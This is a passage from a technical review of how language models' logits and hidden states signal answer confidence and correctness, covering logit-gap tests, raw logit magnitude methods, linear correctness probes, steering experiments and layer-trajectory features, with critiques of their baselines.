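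They borrowed their tests from research on how animals and people make decisions. In the standard model, the true evidence $\Delta$ is combined with noise $\varepsilon$ to give an internal value

$$d=\Delta+\varepsilon$$

The sign of $d$ determines the choice, and the size of $d$ determines how likely the choice is to be right. If the logit gap tracks $d$, it should have four properties:

- Stronger evidence for an answer makes the model choose it more often.
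- The gap moves steadily towards an answer as the evidence for it grows.
- Among equally difficult questions, choices with a larger gap are more often right.
- As evidence gets stronger, the average size of the gap rises for right choices and falls for errors.

The last property, called the folded-X pattern, is the least intuitive. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When the evidence is 0.5, the average size of $d$ is 1.0 for right choices and 0.64 for errors. When the evidence is 2, the averages are 2.1 and 0.37. Errors are rarer with stronger evidence because the noise has to outweigh it, and when it does, the margin is usually small.

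In the contrast task, Qwen 2.5 7B was given two patches of visual noise and had to pick the one with higher contrast. Because the model always gives the same logits for the same image, the researchers generated many images with the same difference in contrast but different random noise. They predicted whether each choice was right using the difference in contrast (AUROC 0.864), the size of the logit gap (0.907), and both together (0.926). So the gap contains information about how a particular image affected the model, beyond how hard the comparison was.

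The folded-X pattern also appeared. The gap grew with evidence when the model chose correctly (a slope of +8.08) and shrank with evidence when it made errors (−1.11). The model also had all four properties when it compared the sizes of two circles and when it judged whether a shape was round or angular. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3 gave the same results on the tasks they could do, except that Gemma 3's gap on errors stayed flat in the contrast task.

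The folded-X pattern also appeared when Qwen judged which of two cities had more people. But the model was right only 61.8% of the time, and the gap's AUROC was just 0.59, so a score can have the expected pattern and still be of little use for finding mistakes.

Because the logit gap determines the choice, almost any graded score with random, bell-shaped noise would produce the same pattern. The pattern would not hold if the model had strong misconceptions, because some errors would come with large gaps despite strong evidence for the right answer. The result is good evidence that such errors don't dominate in these simple tasks, but it doesn't rule them out on factual questions in general.

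Kumaran and colleagues then let Qwen withdraw its answers in the contrast task. The prompt told it to abstain if its confidence in an answer was below 60%. It abstained on 87.7% of trials, even though its original answers on those trials were right 91.2% of the time. The few answers it kept were 99.95% accurate. It mostly withheld the answers with the smallest gaps, and its decisions matched a rule based only on gap size on 91.6% of trials. Two random policies with the same abstention rate would agree on about 78%. Qwen therefore chose well which answers to withhold, but withheld far more than the 60% threshold warranted.

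The folded-X pattern disappeared in complex visual reasoning, where Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about blurred scenes of simple objects, such as whether two groups contained the same number. The gap still helped to predict correctness, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 over the amount of blur alone. But as the images got clearer, the gap on errors stayed roughly flat in three of four tests and rose in the other, rather than falling. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of their account. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, they argue, so the standard model no longer makes a clear prediction. That is reasonable, but it leaves the account with support only in tasks simple enough for researchers to specify the evidence.

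Even there, the four properties can't show whether the gap is a calibrated probability in another form or raw evidence not adjusted for its reliability. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the strength and reliability of the evidence independently.

### Raw logit size as evidence

Some researchers think that softmax discards information about confidence. In an example from *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 is asked to name a US president and gives "Barack" a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also be right. The paper argues that the size of the logits can distinguish having several good answers from lacking knowledge, because logits grow as a model sees more examples of a situation in training.

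Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits $\alpha_k$ and treats them as amounts of evidence. It measures the model's lack of knowledge as

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

and combines this with a measure of how evenly the evidence is spread. On TruthfulQA, LogTokU predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 across six Llama models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy.

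However, adding a constant to every logit changes EU but not the model's predictions. The paper notes that the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. But EU is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second, so the second prediction counts as better informed.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. Ma, Chen and colleagues reply that training limits the size of the logits, because the loss can be rewritten as a sum of terms, one of which penalises large logits. But the other terms exactly cancel the constant's effect on that penalty. The loss pushes each token's logit in proportion to $y_t-p_t$, the factor that also scales the updates to its row. These pushes add up to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss never directly raises or lowers the average logit.

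The average logit can still vary between texts, because the token rows can have a component in common. This variation could happen to correlate with how familiar a text is, much as a probe's output might, but that isn't guaranteed, and the correlation could differ between models. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) warns that this shared component can make logits very different even between models with matching predictions, and removes it before comparing logits. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) also excludes it when measuring changes in logits.

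Recomputing LogTokU after subtracting the average row from every row of the unembedding matrix would show where its advantage comes from. The subtraction shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, at least in models without a soft cap on the logits. The advantage would disappear if it came from this shared amount, and survive if it came from differences between logits, which softmax keeps.

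Measuring uncertainty by how much sampled answers differ in meaning fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the measure is then zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics question on which all the samples agree on a wrong answer. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by instead averaging the raw logits of the tokens that the model chose. When all the samples had the same meaning, this method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while the older measure stayed at chance level, 0.5.

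This doesn't show that the size of the logits matters, because a chosen token's logit has two parts:

$$z_t=\ln p_t+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first part is the token's ordinary log-probability, and only the second changes when all the logits shift together. The main comparison was with the measure based on differences in meaning, so the gain could come entirely from the first part. Comparing Semantic Energy with the average log-probability of the same tokens would show whether the second part adds anything. Even so, *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses raw logits as evidence on the grounds that softmax removes their absolute scale.

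## Directions that predict whether an answer is correct

Many researchers look for answer confidence in the hidden state, before the output step. They propose that one or a few directions encode it, so that states that go with right answers lie further along those directions than states that go with wrong ones, regardless of norm. There is good evidence that such directions exist. It is less clear whether they add much information beyond the output probabilities, whether one direction works for every kind of question, or whether the model uses them.

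### How researchers find a correctness direction

The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. Suppose the average is (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1), so a new state of (2.5, 6) counts as right because its first coordinate, 2.5, is greater than 2.

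Logistic regression instead fits a weight vector $\theta$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h+b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. It can tilt the direction to cancel noise that several coordinates share, but it needs more data to do so reliably. Either way, the score is a dot product with the hidden state, and researchers usually measure its AUROC on held-out questions.

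How well a direction identifies correct answers depends on which states are compared to find it. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) first compared states after a right answer with states after no answer. The resulting direction was very consistent across questions, but it mostly captured whether an answer was present. In three small models, it picked the right option only 26% to 35% of the time on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. Comparing right answers with wrong ones raised accuracy to between 45% and 67%.

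A probe also has an advantage over the model's own output because researchers fit it to labels. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) points out that a probe takes the same input as the output step but replaces the difference between two answers' token rows with a direction fitted to recorded outcomes. If a model often fails on one topic, the probe can learn to predict errors by recognising the topic, even if the model has no representation of its own errors.

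On yes-or-no questions, a linear probe can't measure token confidence from the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits alone. Confident "yes" and confident "no" answers lie at opposite ends of the gap's direction, with unsure answers in the middle, so no single cut-off separates sure from unsure.

### How many dimensions the signal needs

Cho and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this kind, *The Confidence Manifold*, on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions. They gave each model a question followed by a correct or incorrect answer from the dataset, then used logistic regression on the last token's state to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. AUROC ranged from 0.80 in GPT-2 small to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B.

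They then used partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels, and trained probes on different numbers of these directions. In every model, the probes did best with two to eight dimensions, though a single dimension came within 0.07 of the peak AUROC. In GPT-2 small, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

Cho and colleagues conclude that only a few dimensions carry the signal and that the others add noise. Performance could also drop with more dimensions because too many weights are being fitted to too few examples. In GPT-2 small, logistic regression on the full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the best small subspace.

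Results from Gemma-3-4B support the second explanation. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict errors before the model began to answer, and tested each probe on a dataset not used to train it. Using only 250 of the 2,560 coordinates, chosen at random, raised average AUROC from 0.627 to 0.677 on medical questions and from 0.763 to 0.788 on reading comprehension. Choosing the coordinates carefully raised it only slightly more, to 0.689 and 0.807. Since random coordinates have no special connection to correctness, most of the gain must come from having fewer weights to fit. So the number of dimensions at which a probe works best isn't necessarily the number the model uses.

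Nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Inside the small subspace, Cho and colleagues scored each state $x$ by its distance from the average right state $\mu_c$ and the average wrong state $\mu_i$:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)=\frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}}{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}+e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|}}$$

The score is 0.5 where the two distances are equal. These points form a flat boundary perpendicular to the line between the averages, so a state's position along that one direction determines which side it falls on. This rule, nearest-neighbour voting and classifiers with curved boundaries all came within 0.02 of the linear probe. Using two or three centres per class instead of one made the results slightly worse.

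Norm correlated only weakly with correctness in these tests (below 0.15). Label-free features, which are treated separately from the trained probes in the paper, reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.62. Armstrong and colleagues scaled every state to length 1 before computing their directions, so those directions can't depend on norm.

### What steering and erasure tested

To test whether the direction affects the model, Cho and colleagues added it to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while the model answered 617 held-out questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct". Adding a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Across six models, the difference in error rate between the two strongest pushes ranged from 2.8 to 10 percentage points.

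The direction has a modest influence on answers, but this doesn't show that the model uses it as a measure of confidence. Steering could, for example, make answers more cautious, which would help on questions designed to draw out false claims.

In another test, Cho and colleagues erased the direction from the hidden states of five models, and a linear classifier's AUROC fell to chance (0.48 to 0.51). They correctly call the direction necessary for detection, but the erasure method is designed to defeat linear classifiers. Testing whether the model depends on the direction would require erasing it during generation and measuring how the answers or their probabilities change.

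They also searched for the smallest subspace in which swapping components between a right and a wrong example flips "predicted correctness". The best size was one to five dimensions in the five models tested. But if the prediction is the classifier's output, as that phrase suggests, this test has the same limitation as erasure.

### Why misconceptions separate correctness from token confidence

Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for matching what people write. If many texts repeat a misconception, the model learns to give it a high probability, so its token confidence is high for a false answer.

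The hidden state could still contain information that the answer's logits don't reflect. Suppose the difference between the rows for two answers is (2, 0). The states (1.1, 3) and (1.1, −3) both give the first answer log odds of 2.2, or a probability of 90%. If the second coordinate tends to be positive for facts and negative for misconceptions, a probe can separate the two cases even though the model's confidence is the same in both.

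TruthfulQA is where probes have their largest advantage. The table shows AUROC for the probe and three scores based on the output. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, and semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning:

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
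| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The distance rule has almost no advantage over P(True) on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets of science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims, while the distance rule reached 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues therefore don't claim that hidden states are better in general.

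Even the TruthfulQA result may overstate what the models represent. GPT-2 small is a weak model with 124 million parameters and is unlikely to encode the truth behind most of these misconceptions, yet its probe reached 0.80. The probe may be detecting differences in wording between the dataset's true and false answers. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation, and their probe still worked on unseen paraphrases, but a paraphrase can keep features such as hedging or negation. A classifier trained only on the words of the answers would be a useful control.

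The probe also classifies answers that the researchers supply. Recognising a true statement in a prompt is different from detecting an error in an answer the model has just produced.

### Whether hidden states add to a strong baseline

Armstrong and colleagues reported that, with 50 labelled questions and no other training, their direction identified the right ARC-Challenge option 80% of the time in Qwen-2.5-7B. Choosing the option with the highest average log-probability per token was right 48% of the time. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction separated right from wrong options with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

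But that baseline was weak because it scored each option's text separately, so common wording could outweigh correctness, and the four options never appeared together in the prompt. Listing the options and comparing the probabilities of their letters would have been a stronger baseline.

The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose by 38 to 52 percentage points across five models. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that hidden states have a clear advantage on questions about misconceptions but little on ordinary questions. A stronger baseline might therefore have removed much of the gain on the science questions.

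The method also failed on free text, where answers vary much more in wording and length than listed options do. On TriviaQA, choosing among five generated answers with the ARC direction gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7%.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a stronger baseline from the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. They trained it on the same labels as the hidden-state probe and then measured how much the hidden state added. Both tasks were about cybersecurity:

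| Task | AUROC gain, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling catalogue identifiers | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.029 | 0.060 |

Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response. The first task left little room for improvement, because the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98 in Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise which ones were invented.

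A question's category alone can be a strong baseline for predicting whether a model's answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that using hidden states improved prediction accuracy by at most 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, which is within the variation between test folds. On obscure questions, using them lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The paper argues that a model has to represent a decision it makes, such as whether to refuse, but does not have to represent how its output relates to the world.

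*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether a program will pass its tests, against 0.657 for prompt length. The result covers 444 programming tasks and was consistent across 50 random splits. But prompt length is a weak baseline, and the probe may partly be detecting how hard the task is.

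Signals closer to the output can also predict correctness as well as the full hidden state. In *LLM Microscope*, a classifier that used each layer's logit-lens predictions had 77.6% accuracy in predicting whether Llama 2 7B's TriviaQA answers were correct, compared with 70.2% for the best hidden-state classifier. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the hidden-state classifier did better, with 78.2% against 75.1%. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model for its confidence after it had answered gave 78.9% accuracy, slightly better than either classifier.

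### Whether one direction works across tasks

A general measure of answer confidence should work on questions unlike those used to find it. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on the three ordinary datasets. They also trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on one that they had left out:

| Model | TruthfulQA only, tested elsewhere | Several datasets, tested on another |
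|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Joint training helped all five instruction-tuned models but hardly helped the GPT-2 models. The instruction-tuned models were also larger, so it isn't clear whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA failed badly on the HaluEval dataset, scoring 0.18 to 0.47, so they often ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction had a cosine of only 0.08 with the TruthfulQA direction. This near-perfect score may mean that HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in some obvious feature of the text.

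Mixing datasets worked less well for Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used the models' own answers on seven datasets, which included biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well between similar sets of trivia questions but poorly to mathematics. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Combining the six separate directions in the best possible proportions, using labels from the seventh, didn't match that probe either.

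These results are compatible because a transferred probe can be much better than chance and still much worse than a probe trained for the target task. Cho and colleagues mainly made the first comparison, on fairly similar question-answering tasks, whereas Azizian and colleagues made the second.

Jafar and colleagues found that probes performed only moderately worse when tested on a different dataset of the same kind. AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 between medical datasets and from 0.759 to 0.709 between reading-comprehension datasets. But probes trained on one kind and tested on the other averaged 0.500 and 0.489, no better than chance.

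"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these directions. Azizian and colleagues use it for pairs with a cosine below 0.5. Random vectors in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 is good evidence of shared structure. In their data, pairs of probes with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

Estimation error also lowers cosines. Armstrong and colleagues found cosines of at most 0.10 between directions for science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA in Llama-3.1-8B. Each direction came from 50 questions or fewer. For the science questions, the average difference between right and wrong states was 11.2 times as long as the typical spread of one coordinate. Random error alone would produce a vector about $\sqrt{4096/50}\approx9$ times as long. By these figures, two separate samples of 50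 questions from the *same* task would give directions with a cosine of only about

$$1-\frac{4096/50}{11.2^2}\approx0.35$$

The transfer results also contradicted the claim that science and biology have unrelated directions. The science direction raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on biology questions by 20 points over the log-probability baseline, while the direction computed from biology questions didn't raise it at all. Armstrong and colleagues blamed the biology direction's failure on the small number of biology examples. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the science and biology directions also had a cosine similarity of 0.31, far too high to be chance.

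Factual questions probably share a direction that predicts whether an answer is correct, at least within a given format, but there is no good evidence for one that also covers misconceptions, reading comprehension and mathematics. A probe that works well on one benchmark may be useless on another, and a user could not tell this from its scores.

### Readable accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can differ from the accuracy that a probe predicts from its hidden states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), one probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation on test questions and the second explained 85%. The cosine between their directions stayed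 below 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain accurate information about their own reliability but do not express it. The low cosine is weak evidence for this because readings along two directions at right angles can still be correlated, as with the count probe and the digit rows. To show a mismatch, researchers need to compare the predictions themselves.

The cosine also depended on how the directions were found. With differences of means instead of fitted probes, it reached up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. The paper attributes this reversal to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. But the prompt in its appendix asks for the rating before the solution, and the hidden states were taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.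 Something else about the longer prompt must cause the reversal, perhaps preparation for the task ahead.

The steering results are stronger. Miao and Ungar averaged the differences between a model's states when it expressed high and low confidence in the same question, then added multiples of that vector during generation. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 18% to 86% depending on the multiple. A vector computed from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia, general knowledge and TruthfulQA, though its effect in Qwen2.5-7B was small. So the model uses this direction, or one closely aligned with it, when it states a confidence. Miao and Ungar didn't steer along the accuracy direction, so there is no equivalent evidence that the model uses that one.

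They then used the accuracy probe to set the right amount of steering for each mathematics problem:

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% |

The paper reports a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its figures give 3.4 to 10.6 times. All the new information comes from the probe, which was trained and calibrated on problems from the same dataset. Displaying the probe's estimate directly would presumably be at least as accurate, without steering. A fairer baseline would use the same labelled problems to correct the model's original ratings.

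*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found a closer link between internal uncertainty and behaviour. Its directions were derived from the uncertainty in the model's answer logits on multiple-choice questions, not from labels of right and wrong. They carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence, and to decisions about whether to delegate a question or answer it. Steering the model along these directions changed how often it delegated.

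Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The paper concludes that they are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary, so the model can probably reach the same decision in other ways. This is some of the best evidence that a model uses an uncertainty direction for more than one purpose. But the direction represents token confidence, so it could make the model delegate less often when the model is confident but wrong.

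### Confidence from the path through the layers

Two hidden states can reach the same point by different paths through the network. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues tested whether the path helps to predict errors in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026). They recorded each layer's update, which is the vector its feed-forward block added at the last prompt token, and described the sequence of updates with eleven features. These include how large each update is relative to the average, whether successive updates point the same way, and how directly the path reaches its end.

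One feature divides the length of the updates' sum by the sum of their lengths. For the updates (3, 0) and (0, 4), this is 5/7, or 0.71. If the second update is (4, 0), the path is straight and the value is 1. If it is (−2, 0), the second update mostly cancels the first and the value is 0.2. Doubling every update doesn't change these values, so the method ignores the overall norm but uses the relative lengths of the updates, which a single final direction doesn't preserve.

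The features go into a linear probe along with the probability of the model's chosen answer. Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models on five sets of four-option questions. They ranked answers by confidence and measured the error rate among the most confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. Lower values are better:

| Model and task | Answer probability | Path features and probability | Probe on raw states |
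|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 26.5 | 22.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, checking summaries | 42.2 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking dialogue | 24.0 | 19.7 | 13.7 |

The path-based probe beat answer probability in 41 of 45 cases, and its gains were largest where answer probability did worst. It matched or beat a nonlinear probe on raw hidden states in 24 cases.

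Answer probability is again a weak baseline, because it uses no labels, whereas the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions for each model and task. The probe's eleven features become 560 inputs for a 28-layer model, because each layer has its own set and each feature also appears multiplied by the answer probability. A classifier trained on the four answer logits would be a fairer comparison, since it could learn to correct for a model's bias towards particular letters.

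The patterns also varied by task. When models checked summaries, errors were associated with large updates in late layers that conflicted with the state built up so far. In reading comprehension, the signal was weaker and spread over many layers. In early tests on datasets left out of training, the method predicted correctness better than answer probability did in only some cases. Eusebi and colleagues didn't intervene on the path either, so an unusual path might cause errors or might only indicate a difficult question. Changing the late updates while leaving the earlier layers alone would help distinguish these possibilities.
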